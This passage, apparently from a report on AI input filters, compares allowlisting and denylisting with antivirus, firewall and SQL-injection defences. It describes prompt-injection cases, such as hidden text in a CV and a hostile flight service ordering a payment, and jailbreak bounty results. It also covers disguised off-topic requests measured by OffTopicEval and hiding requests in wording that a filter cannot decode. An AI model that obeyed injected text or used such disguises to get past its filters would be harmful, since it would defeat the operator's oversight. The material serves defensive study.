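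Oblakov and colleagues fixed their alterations in advance, so nobody in the test could study the guard's mistakes and try again, as real attackers can. Anthropic paid people to adapt their attacks to the final version of its system, and they made one high-risk finding in about 198,000 attempts.

One find is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the final version had been exactly as vulnerable as the earlier design, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests being compared also used different main models, questions and payments. The rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. That find took 30 hours of work, which is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker but not for a determined group.

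The find was not a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did discover universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, the version before the final one, but only with substantial effort. Sharma and colleagues had expected further testing to expose weaknesses, and proposed combining the classifiers with other defences, such as rapid retraining after a new attack.

Even a successful attack can make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that got past the earlier design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. That difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

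### When the filter stops working

A filter can also fail even when its classifier works correctly. One contestant in the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the replies. A bug in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag.

A filter gives no verdict during an outage, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether the system will let every message through (*fail open*) or block every message (*fail closed*). HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses 11.5% of harmful texts on the Russian set when it is running. During an outage, failing open would raise that to 100%, and failing closed would block every harmless message too.

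This choice is separate from the choice between default deny and default allow, which applies to messages that the filter has examined and found on no list. A bank could run a strict intended-use filter and still let every message through when the filter crashes.

Suppose the bank's filter is down for an hour in which about 400 messages arrive. At 20 harmful messages in 10,000, on average fewer than one of the 400 will be harmful. If the chatbot can only answer questions, the bank might reasonably keep it running. If the chatbot can also move money, one harmful message could do more damage than annoying 400 customers, and attackers would have a reason to cause an outage. The bank could then stop the chatbot from making payments until the filter is back, but let it keep answering questions about opening hours.

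## Attacks nobody has seen before: the record of application allowlisting

A developer can't train a classifier on an attack that nobody has invented yet. Supporters of default deny argue that a filter doesn't need to recognise an attack if it refuses everything unfamiliar. The longest practical test of this argument is *application allowlisting*, in which a computer runs only the programs its owner has approved. It has strong official backing, but its best results depend on a property of files that prompts don't have.

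### How a computer decides what to run

In 1990, according to Bontchev, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proposed "integrity shells", which would run a program only if a stored checksum showed that nobody had altered it. Modern versions work in much the same way. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a NIST publication, describe a process that amounts to this:

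1. A user or another program asks to start a file.
2. The allowlisting software works out the file's cryptographic hash, its publisher's digital signature or the folder it is in.
3. The software looks for a match on its list.
4. If it finds one, the file runs. If not, the software blocks the file, asks someone what to do, or lets it run and records the fact, depending on how the owner has set it up.

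A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters computed from the whole file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is strong, nobody can practically build a different file with the same hash. A *digital signature* shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. The folder, or *path*, shows only where the file is.

| Check | How a harmful file could pass | When the list needs an edit |
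|---|---|---|
| Hash | Someone approves the file by mistake | Whenever a program changes |
| Publisher's signature | An attacker has the publisher's signing key, or uses an old version with a known flaw | When the owner approves a new publisher, or a publisher changes its key |
| Path | Someone saves the file in an approved folder | When the owner approves a new folder |

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining hashes with signatures. They also describe a mode of allowlisting software that blocks only files on a denylist, so buying the software doesn't by itself guarantee default deny.

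Antivirus software traditionally blocks known malware instead. Its makers get a sample of new malware, work out a pattern that identifies it (confusingly, also called a signature) and send the pattern to their customers. Bontchev gives the example of the Storm malware family, whose servers made a new variant for every download and released about 54,000 in one week. A computer with a list of approved hashes would have refused all 54,000 because none was on the list. Bontchev admits that scanners are also bad at stopping a program built for a single victim, because the attacker has finished with it by the time the antivirus company receives a sample.

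*SoK* (van Nielen, Oliveri and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 250,000 new malware samples a day, up from the roughly 5,000 a month that Bontchev reported in 2007. Many antivirus products now look for suspicious behaviour as well as known patterns, which helps them detect new malware but makes them more likely to block something harmless.

### The evidence in its favour

ICS-CERT, a team in the US Department of Homeland Security, dealt with attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Adds ICS Whitelisting Guide to Site* (2016), the team estimated that application allowlisting would have mitigated 38% of the incidents reported to it in 2014 and 2015.

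ICS-CERT made this estimate in hindsight, and "mitigated" may mean that the attack would have done less damage, not that it would have failed. No allowlist could have stopped all 245 incidents that ICS-CERT (2015) counted in fiscal 2014. The methods it listed included scanning networks and sending database commands through web applications, neither of which requires a new program to run on the victim's computer.

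Industrial systems are also an unusual place to try allowlisting. Sedgewick and colleagues note that these systems run only a few specialised programs, which can make them easier to cover than the computers in an ordinary office. But a mistaken block can do more harm there, because the equipment has to keep working.

Australia's government has promoted application allowlisting for years. The Cyber Security Operations Centre's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) put it first in a numbered list of defences, ahead of installing security updates. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents*, the current version of that advice, calls it application control and rates it "Essential". The Directorate says its guidance draws on its experience of responding to incidents, looking for weaknesses in government systems and testing them with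 simulated attacks. The ranking is therefore a judgement by people who see many real intrusions, rather than a measurement of how well each defence works.

The directorate now plans to retire the Essential Eight, its short list of core defences, which includes application control. The reason is the move to cloud services, not a failure of application control. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, the directorate's Chris Horlyck explains that the directorate designed the list for offices that ran their own computers, as most then did. The replacement will put more weight on results and less on particular technologies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to expect "strong alignment" between the replacement and the controls they already have.

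Sedgewick and colleagues write that allowlisting "can be significantly more effective" than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware. They infer this from how the two methods work and give no percentage.

None of these sources compares similar organisations with and without allowlists. Such a comparison is hardly necessary for attacks that depend on running a new file. If a computer runs only files whose hashes are on its list, these attacks fail however ingenious the file is. The share of attacks that depend on a new file does need measuring. ICS-CERT's 38% is a rough estimate for industrial sites, and it means allowlisting would not have mitigated most incidents there.

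### Attacks that need no new program

An attacker can also use programs that are already on the list. Windows comes with tools that let administrators change settings, schedule tasks and run scripts, and intruders like them because legitimate tools attract little suspicion. Security researchers call this *living off the land*.

*Survivalism*, a 2021 paper by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, measured how often malware uses legitimate tools. The researchers collected 31.8 million samples, nearly all of them malware, and obtained reports on what about 16 million did when run in a test environment. They searched the reports for legitimate tools that each sample had started. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used at least one, compared with 26.26% of samples linked to the most sophisticated groups, many of them state-backed, and 2.05% of harmless programs.

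The 9.41% figure does not measure the share of attacks that get past an allowlist. The samples were themselves program files, so a strict allowlist would have stopped them before they could start any of the tools. The study would also miss any attack that used only approved programs and left no malware file to collect. Still, the results suggest that skilled attackers have plenty of practice with trusted tools and could rely on them more if allowlists became common.

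Antivirus software doesn't reliably fill this gap. Barr-Smith and colleagues tried to open a remote connection using six legitimate Windows programs, testing each against ten popular antivirus products. The products caught 4 of the 60 combinations. Nine months later, after the researchers had warned the companies, the products caught 25, but the researchers still got through in 19 of those cases by changing the code they delivered. Some companies said stricter rules would produce too many false blocks, because administrators use the same tools for similar purposes.

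Microsoft's answer is a denylist of some of Windows' own programs, which it recommends blocking unless the owner has a good reason to run them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* requires organisations at the upper two of its three security levels to use Microsoft's list as well as their allowlist. The top level also requires a denylist of drivers with known flaws. Owners need these lists partly because they approve software in bulk, since going through Windows one file at a time would be very tedious. An owner who approves everything signed by Microsoft also approves the administrators' tools. Anthropic's researchers also combined the two approaches, but they started with a classifier for forbidden uses and found that it worked better with a list of permitted chemistry.

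Bontchev raised a more basic problem, which is that allowlisting software has to determine what counts as a program. A browser runs a script on a web page as a program, but a text editor treats the same script as text. He named more than fifteen scripting languages powerful enough to write viruses in, many so obscure that the makers of allowlisting products had probably never heard of them. The CodeRed worm was never saved as a file. It spread from one computer's memory to another's as a web request, exploiting a flaw in software that was supposed to be there. Bontchev thought that a denylist could at least block those requests once someone had identified them, but that allowlisting network traffic was "a hopeless task".

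Later rules cover more than ordinary program files. The Australian Signals Directorate's regularly updated *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) requires even organisations at its first level to control scripts, software libraries and installers. It warns that its highest level won't stop attackers who are willing to put enough time, money and effort into one target.

### Who vouches for the programs on the list

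Someone has to decide that a program is safe before it goes on an allowlist. In *Application whitelisting*, Szappanos (2007) argued that the people doing this relied on the same antivirus scanners that allowlists were supposed to replace. They either scanned a program themselves or trusted its publisher, which had scanned it before release. Szappanos, who worked for the antivirus company VirusBuster, called the result "inverted blacklisting".

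If an owner uses a scanner and an allowlist that each miss 10% of new malware, and their misses are independent, only 1% gets past both. If the allowlist was compiled with the same scanner, as much as 10% may still get through. Making the allowlist independent would take far more work, because an analyst can call a file malicious at the first harmful instruction but has to check every part of it before calling it clean.

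Szappanos's objection applies only to files that somebody submits for approval. Malware that arrives in an employee's email is never submitted, so a list of approved hashes will block it even if every scanner would have missed it.

Bit9, whose global list of software Bontchev had criticised, defended itself in the same magazine. Its chief security officer, Poynter (2007), in *Friendly whitelisting and other innovations*, agreed that managing a list file by file was impractical, but said the technology had advanced. He compared the task to controlling entry to an office building, where the company checks employees' backgrounds once and gives them badges instead of repeating the check every morning. Similarly, an IT department tests software before sending it to employees' computers, so the allowlist can automatically approve whatever the department sends. Poynter claimed that no untrusted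 software could then run, including malware nobody had seen before.

Both men recommended using several defences together, so they disagreed mainly about whether ordinary companies could keep a list. Poynter made the stronger case for companies with a competent IT department, but his solution moves the risk to the sources a computer trusts, which attackers then have good reason to break into. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that compromising one trusted publisher or updater can expose every computer that depends on it.

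That later happened to Bit9, which disclosed in February 2013 that intruders had got into its network and used one of its certificates to sign malware. The malware could then pass as trusted software on its customers' computers. An allowlist containing only hashes would have blocked those files, because a valid signature doesn't make a new file's hash match one on the list.

### What it costs to run

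Sedgewick and colleagues advise owners to start in *audit mode*, which lets every program run and records those not on the list. Owners can then add the legitimate programs before they start blocking, as Uber does with its AI filter in shadow mode. An owner who draws up the list from an infected computer may approve the malware, so their guide recommends starting from a fresh installation.

Sawyer (2007), in *Blacklisting Meets Whitelisting*, thought the job could become unwieldy outside a small, tightly controlled network, even with audit mode. Sawyer worked on the security team at the University of Florida, and universities have many users with many different programs.

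The list also needs constant upkeep. When a publisher repairs a security flaw, the repaired program has a new hash. Until someone adds that hash, the allowlist blocks the repaired version and still allows the flawed one. WeLiveSecurity's *White listing the end of antivirus* (2008) pointed out this problem. Someone must then remove the old hash, or an attacker can still exploit the flawed version. Owners can avoid most of this work by naming their update software as a *trusted updater*, which automatically adds anything it installs to the list. Like Poynter's badges, this saves work by trusting a source instead of checking each file.

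Sedgewick and colleagues say that owners of larger systems will need dedicated staff, although a system that is expensive to maintain can still save money if it prevents more incidents. They suggest starting with a few computers, partly to give the help desk and users time to learn how the system works. They also report that users commonly discover the software and switch it off, which is one reason many products run invisibly. The Australian Signals Directorate rates the upfront cost of application control as high, and its maintenance cost and users' likely resistance as medium.

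Small firms may find even a medium maintenance cost too high. Briggs (2026), in *The ASD Is Retiring the Essential Eight*, writes that a firm with 40 staff cannot realistically maintain an allowlist without hiring someone to do it, and that the list "rots within a year". Briggs is not a neutral source, because Briggs's company earns its money managing small firms' computers. But Sedgewick and colleagues also consider allowlisting generally infeasible for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally.

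### What carries over to prompts

An allowlist of hashes stops new malware because it refuses any file that doesn't match the list, and because it requires an exact match, which an attacker can't produce with a new file. An intended-use filter for an AI model can also refuse by default, but it can't require exact matches.

If a bank allowlisted prompts by their hashes, the filter would refuse almost every customer, because "What is my balance?" and "whats my balance" have different hashes. Exact matching works only if the bank writes the messages itself, for example as buttons that customers can press. If customers can type what they like, the filter has to check whether a message resembles banking business, and an attacker can make a harmful message resemble it.

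Leeder (2008), who worked for the antivirus company Sophos, argued in a discussion among Linux developers that allowlists have to match much more exactly than denylists, because malware authors will try to make their programs look like authorised ones. A denylist can match loosely because developers of good software "aren't trying to look like malware". By that reasoning, an intended-use filter that judges meaning matches loosely where attackers have a reason to imitate permitted inputs.

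Leeder's point about denylists applies less well to AI filters. Some honest customers sound like criminals without trying to, because they ask about the same subjects, as Anthropic found with harmless chemistry questions. Loose matching therefore causes errors in both kinds of AI filter, though only the intended-use filter gives attackers a reason to write about banking.

A little algebra separates the benefit of the default from that of exact matching. Let *d* be the share of new attacks that their authors disguise as legitimate requests. Let *u* be the share of undisguised attacks that pass the filter, and *v* the share of disguised ones that pass. The share of all new attacks that pass is then

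(1 − *d*)*u* + *dv*.

A list of hashes stops practically all attacks that need a new file, whether or not the file is disguised. A classifier may let through very few undisguised attacks, as in GovTech's tests on randomly paired harmful prompts, but a much larger share of disguised ones. Suppose it passes 1% of undisguised attacks and 40% of disguised ones. If attackers disguise one attack in twenty, about 3% of all attacks pass. If they learn to disguise every attack, 40% pass, even though the owner hasn't changed anything.

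The default therefore still protects a chatbot from people who paste in a jailbreak they found online, even one that appeared that morning, as long as it doesn't look like a banking question. The default protects the chatbot much less from someone who has studied what it is for.

Messages that pass the filter also reach a model that, like the Windows tools intruders use, can do far more than the bank needs. The difficulty Bontchev described in telling programs from data also gets worse, because a language model may follow an instruction in any text it reads. Horlyck told iTnews that prompt injection differed enough from the threats conventional controls address to need its own treatment.

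Microsoft's list suggests removing powerful tools that the application doesn't need, a defence that doesn't depend on judging the message. Nobody can trick a chatbot into sending money if it has no connection to the payment system. If the chatbot does need to make payments, the bank can return to exact matching at that point. It can't list every way a customer might ask to pay the electricity bill, but it can allow payments only to account numbers the customer has already approved, and rewording the request won't get a new account number past that check.

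## Recognising the permitted: input validation and disguised requests

An allowlist protects a system only if software can identify what belongs on it. Supporters of intended-use filters expect software to detect most disguised requests, but critics doubt that it can. Web developers face the same problem because website forms accept text from strangers. They usually use *input validation*, which means checking that data has the expected format before a program uses it. This works almost perfectly for dates and account numbers but much less well for free text.

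### Dates, surnames and comment boxes

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, recommends allowlists for validation. According to OWASP's *C5* (2018), a program should check first that the data has the right form and then that it makes sense. A date field might require four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. The entry "2026-02-31" has the right form but fails the second check, because February never has 31 days.

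The set of permitted entries can be enormous, as long as the developer has an exact rule for recognising its members. OWASP's sample rule for usernames allows 3 to 16 characters, each a lower-case letter, a digit or an underscore. More than 10²⁵ usernames qualify, yet a program can check any entry instantly and without error.

The right pattern can also exclude the characters an attack needs. According to MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a field that accepts only the digits 0 to 9 effectively prevents injection attacks, because nobody can write a database command using only digits.

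Surnames are harder to validate. MITRE's example is O'Reilly, a common name with an apostrophe. Programs usually query databases in a language called SQL, where an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text, so an attacker can use one to add a command. Banning apostrophes turns away everyone called O'Reilly, deleting them records the wrong name, and allowing them lets in the character the attacker needs. OWASP also warns that a valid email address can still contain an attack.

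No useful pattern can define valid input for a comment box, because customers may write about anything, in any alphabet, and someone asking for help with a program has a good reason to paste in code. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python* quotes OWASP's view that free-text fields are the hardest to validate, and criticises the official guidance on them as vague and discouraging.

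### Gaps in denylists and dangerous entries in allowlists

Developers who can't define good input often list bad input instead. MITRE has a separate catalogue entry, *CWE-184*, for incomplete denylists. One of its examples is a web application that an attacker could trick into loading hostile code from another site. Its filter refused addresses that began with "http" or "https", but the developers had forgotten "ftp", an older way of transferring files. GCVE's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* identifies the flaw as CVE-2005-2782, which dates it to 2005.

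Developers of AI software have repeated the mistake. In another of MITRE's examples, a program for generating text with large language models had a denylist meant to keep users out of private folders. The list omitted the backslash, which Windows uses to separate folder names, so attackers could delete files.

MITRE advises developers to use denylists only to detect suspicious activity and to rely on other protections that recognise good input. A filter that classifies input by its meaning is less likely to fail because of a single missing character, but it can also have gaps, as Oblakov and colleagues' guard did with alterations missing from its training data.

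Allowlists fail too, usually because an entry permits more than its author realised. MITRE classifies these failures as *CWE-183*. Three of its five examples involve a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. The attackers escaped by using functions that the sandbox's allowlist permitted, much as intruders use approved Windows administration tools.

MITRE's catalogue doesn't show how common this is, but in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) measured it for one widely used kind of allowlist, the Content Security Policy. A website can send this policy to each visitor's browser to list the hosts from which the browser may load scripts. If an attacker slips a script into the page, the browser should refuse to run it. The researchers examined a search engine's copy of about 100 billion web pages and found 26,011 different policies,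 in use on almost 1.7 million hosts. They could bypass 94.72% of the policies.

The permitted hosts were a major cause. Of the 15 hosts that websites most often trusted for scripts, 14 offered something an attacker could use to run other code. As a result, 75.81% of the policies had allowlists that an attacker could get around. Some policies were weak simply because they also allowed scripts written directly into the page, where an attacker's script often ends up.

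The browsers applied these lists correctly, but each entry named a whole host, which might serve thousands of files, when the website needed only one or two of them. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended dropping the list of hosts and marking each approved script with a *nonce*, a random value that changes every time the page loads. An attacker can't guess the value, so the browser again has an exact test for which scripts to run.

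A bank's allowlist for its chatbot has the same weakness if an entry reads "questions about cards". The bank has a few dozen ordinary questions in mind, but the entry also covers questions about how criminals copy cards.

### How developers dealt with database injection

*SQL injection* is an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. It works when a program builds the command by joining its own words to whatever the visitor typed. Developers could try to filter out hostile text, but OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* puts a different defence first, the *parameterised query*. It works like this:

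1. The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a placeholder where the customer's name will go.
2. The program gives the database this command.
3. The program sends the text that the customer typed separately, as the value of the placeholder.
4. The database looks for a customer whose name matches that text exactly.

With a parameterised query, in OWASP's words, "the database will always distinguish between code and data". If an attacker types a command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no match. The surname field can therefore accept O'Reilly, and a comment box can accept an essay on SQL injection with examples. A filter has to trade false blocks against false passes, but a parameterised query prevents the attack without refusing any input.

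The sources disagree about how far this has solved the problem in practice. OWASP calls SQL injection flaws "very common", while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says websites now rarely have them. Both recommend parameterised queries, so the disagreement seems to be about how many developers use them.

OWASP still recommends allowlists for the parts of a command that can't be placeholders. For example, a customer may want to sort a list in ascending or descending order. OWASP suggests turning that choice into a yes or a no. The program then uses the answer to pick one of two words the developer has already written, so none of the customer's text goes into the command.

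### Why language models lack this defence

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that nobody can build a parameterised query for a language model. A database handles commands and data in different ways, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a candidate's CV, which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has no built-in way to distinguish the recruiter's instructions from the data in the CV.

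Developers can make such attacks harder by training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or by marking where outside text starts and ends. David C thinks these methods are worth using, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

He also warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. This is an argument against simple denylists, but his main point also creates a problem for intended-use filters. If the filter is a language model, it has to process the message to judge it, and the message may contain instructions aimed at the filter. A small classifier that can only return a score is less able to follow such instructions, though careful wording may still lead to a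 wrong score.

David C would rather limit what the system can do. He recommends ordinary software checks on the model's actions, and likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that is processing text from someone has only that person's privileges. For example, while a bank's chatbot is reading a plumber's invoice, it should have no power over the customer's account, because the plumber has none.

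### Measuring disguised requests

Besides using injection, a user can misuse a chatbot by disguising an out-of-scope request as one it is meant to handle. OffTopicEval, the test in which Lei and colleagues put exam questions to 21 single-purpose assistants, measured how often this works on 20 openly available models in English, Chinese and Hindi.

Lei and colleagues started with 3,351 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as anatomy, law and physics. For each assistant, a language model rewrote every question to look like something the assistant would normally handle, without changing what it asked. A banking assistant might get a physics problem presented as part of a customer's query about an account. A second model judged that 98.55% of the rewritten questions still asked for the same thing. The researchers also collected 50 legitimate questions for each assistant, and kept only those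 that three people agreed were in scope.

The scoring uses two rates. *AR* is the share of legitimate questions that the model accepts, and *RR* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × AR × RR / (AR + RR).

Llama-3.3 (70B) accepted 99.62% of legitimate questions in English, and refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic questions and 4.21% of the disguised ones. RR is therefore (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97, and the score is

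2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

An ordinary average of AR and RR would be about 68. The harmonic mean is lower because it stays closer to the smaller number, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

The table shows English results for some of the models. The last four are commercial models whose developers don't release them for download.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
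|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |

In Lei and colleagues' tables, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B) missed an average of 12% of plain off-topic questions and 83% of disguised ones. When introducing their results, they give the second figure as 71%, but that is how many percentage points the models' refusal rate fell when the questions were disguised. The 12 open models in the main comparison missed an average of about 30% of plain questions and 74% of disguised ones.

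The highest-scoring model isn't always the most useful. Mistral (24B) scored highest among the open models, but it refused 27% of legitimate questions. At a bank that receives 9,800 legitimate messages a day, it would wrongly block more than 2,600 of them. Llama-3.3 (70B) would wrongly block only about 37, but it would also answer almost any disguised question. The score weights acceptance and refusal equally, whereas a bank whose customers mostly stay on topic would care more about acceptance.

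The failure isn't inevitable. Two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused at least 95% of disguised questions and accepted almost all of the legitimate ones. Both date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. But the test didn't adapt its disguises to a model's refusals. When Lei and colleagues reworked one coding question, they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer it. They therefore consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for a safe assistant.

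In a comparison of seven Qwen-3 models, reasoning before answering made some more likely to refuse disguised questions and others less likely. The 30B model refused 24% of disguised questions without reasoning and 93% with it, while the 32B model's refusal rate fell from 17% to 4%.

A successful disguise can also weaken the model's refusals for the rest of the conversation. In one test, Lei and colleagues first gave an assistant for personnel questions a disguised request that it was likely to accept, and then asked it something else. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 53% for plain off-topic questions, and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. This favours a separate filter that judges each message by itself, because an earlier success can't influence it, although such a filter would miss a request spread over several messages.

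### Restating the scope

The simplest remedy Lei and colleagues tried was a reminder. After the user's message, the software adds an instruction to set the preceding text aside, look back at the system prompt and then respond appropriately. The table shows the results in English.

| Model | Legitimate accepted, before and after | Disguised refused, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
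| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100%, 98% | 4%, 85% | 54, 95 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 85%, 86% | 24%, 97% | 65, 92 |
| GPT-5 | 99%, 98% | 63%, 73% | 89, 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97%, 57% | 37%, 94% | 80, 71 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74%, 37% | 18%, 69% | 64, 51 |

With the reminder, Llama-3.3 improved greatly and refused almost no additional legitimate questions. It had evidently been able to recognise most of the disguised questions already, but hadn't applied its instructions to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3 became so strict with the same reminder that they refused a large share of legitimate questions. The effect was even stronger for Mistral (24B) in Hindi, where the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 67% to 19%. A developer who adds such a reminder has to test it on the particular model and in every language that customers use.

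The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the message as briefly as possible before responding, which removes much of the disguise. Llama-3.3 then refused 37% of disguised questions, far fewer than with the reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 71% and accepted 82% of legitimate questions, doing better with rewriting than with the reminder.

A longer description of the scope also helped, up to a point. When Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 only the first of the system prompt's eight paragraphs, it refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs, but only 71% with all eight.

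### What the test says about filters

OffTopicEval tests models that are given a scope and also have to answer the question, so it doesn't directly measure a separate intended-use filter. A filter's job is easier in one way, because it only has to judge the message, not solve the physics problem. But the good results for GovTech's classifier and LLMZ+ came from easier messages, so developers could learn more by testing such filters on the disguised questions.

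The legitimate questions were easy too. Because all three people had to agree that a question was in scope, the set probably contains few borderline cases like the request to close a late mother's account. A model that accepted 99% of these questions might do worse with real customers.

Most of the disguised questions were also harmless, and a bank loses little if its chatbot solves a physics problem. Lei and colleagues reply that an assistant which answers a forbidden question has lost control and might fail in more damaging ways. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour an offer its chatbot made. The comparison is weak because that chatbot was discussing the airline's own fares, so even a perfect filter for off-topic requests would have let the customer's question through.

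Disguising a question also made the answer less accurate. In a check on five models, questions rewritten for the banking assistant were answered correctly 12 to 14 percentage points less often than the originals. Someone who wants free homework help may not mind the lower accuracy, but an attacker who needs a long and exact answer might.

### Can any filter catch every disguise?

Theorists have argued that some disguises will always get through. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed that no program can decide for every possible text whether its meaning is permitted. They also described two practical difficulties. If the user and the model can agree on a code, a forbidden message can look like any other text. A user can also break a forbidden task into permitted questions, ask them one at a time, and put the answers together without the model's help.

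Most filters use less computing power than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some language models no such filter can efficiently tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly speaking, the attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

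Default deny doesn't help against such a prompt, because a filter that can't distinguish it from a legitimate one must pass both or block both. A message can be hidden in ordinary choices of wording rather than in gibberish, which would be easy to block. Choosing among the 59,049 wordings of the earlier question about a bank balance can convey almost 16 bits of hidden information (log₂ 59,049 ≈ 15.8).

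The proof shows that vulnerable models can exist, but not that a particular commercial chatbot is one of them or that attackers can easily find the right prompts. A filter can be useful without catching everything, as Anthropic's classifiers were. But for free text, the results rule out the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries gave database developers.

They are much weaker when the permitted set is a small *grammar*, a fixed set of rules that defines every acceptable input. For ordinary software, MITRE recommends that developers describe the valid inputs as a formal language and write a separate recogniser that rejects everything else before it reaches the rest of the program. The recogniser doesn't have to work out what an input means, because the developer has already given each valid input a single meaning.

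Suppose a bank replaces its text box with 20 buttons. Each press carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, whereas a message of 10,000 lower-case letters and spaces, the Protein Data Bank's limit on length, can carry about 47,500 bits. A customer could in principle spell out a secret message with thousands of presses, but the model would have to know the code, and the customer has no button for explaining it. If ordinary software handles the buttons, no model receives the message.

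A grammar has to be restrictive as well as exact. A field that accepts any number of digits has an exact rule, but a user could write a whole message in it by giving each letter of the alphabet a number. The field is safe if ordinary software treats the digits as an amount of money, but less safe if a language model reads them.

An attacker can still get around a grammar by breaking a task into permitted pieces. If a bank allows payments of up to £500 without further checks, a thief with access to the account can take £10,000 in 20 payments. Each payment is valid, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

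### Menus, forms and fixed actions

A menu is the closest a chatbot can come to an allowlist of program hashes. A form gives the customer a little more freedom, and software can check its date, amount and payee fields by pattern and range.

A bank can also let customers type freely and apply the exact test to the action the model produces from their words. For example, the model might turn "send Mum the usual" into an action from a fixed list, such as "pay", with a payee number and an amount. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list, that the customer has approved the payee and that the amount is within the limit, before asking the customer to confirm. This resembles OWASP's advice on sorting, in which the customer's input only selects from options the developer wrote.

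A disguised request for a Python script fails in this system because none of the actions writes code. The protection disappears if one of the actions is "reply" and the model can write any text in the answer. To prevent this, the bank would have to send replies from templates, with gaps for figures such as the balance. An attacker may still trick the model into choosing the wrong action, but the result can be no worse than the most harmful action the software permits.

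*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text from other companies' software. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant to plan a trip to Paris, and the assistant consults a flight search service that an attacker controls. The service's answer includes a note telling the assistant to authorise a $500 payment. Zhang and colleagues propose a barrier that translates outside text into a fixed structure before the assistant uses it. If the structure had fields only for the flight number, times and price, the note would not reach the assistant, but a field for general remarks would let it through.

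The designs differ in how much they leave to judgement and how much they take away from the customer:

| Design | What decides whether the input is permitted | What an attacker can still do | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | An exact match | Misuse a permitted action | Anything not on the menu |
| Form | Patterns and ranges | Enter valid but false details | Room to explain |
| Free text turned into a fixed action | A model picks the action, and ordinary software checks it | Trick the model into picking the wrong action | Answers to open questions |
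| Free text answered by a model | A classifier or the model itself | Disguise almost any request | Little, apart from false blocks |

These losses can defeat the purpose of a chatbot. People use chatbots partly because they don't know what their problem is called or which form to fill in. A customer whose mother has died may find no suitable button, and a template can't answer a question about an unusual will. A longer menu covers more cases, but a customer who has to read 200 options may prefer to phone.

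A bank can require a form for a payment or a change of address, but let a model answer general questions in free text if that model can't access accounts or move money.

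## Keeping the rules current: default-deny firewalls and AI filters

Supporters of each kind of filter say theirs is easier to keep up to date. Those who favour intended-use filters argue that a bank's business changes slowly while attackers keep inventing tricks. Those who favour forbidden-use filters reply that fraud and weapons stay much the same while banks keep launching products. Network firewalls are a good test of these claims because the standard advice is to set them to default deny, and researchers have counted the mistakes in real ones.

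### Four rules ending in "deny all"

Computers send data across a network in small pieces called packets. Each packet carries the address it came from, the address it is going to and a *port number*, which usually identifies the service it is meant for. A packet firewall compares these details with a list of rules. A bank's list might be:

1. Allow anyone to reach the web server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages.
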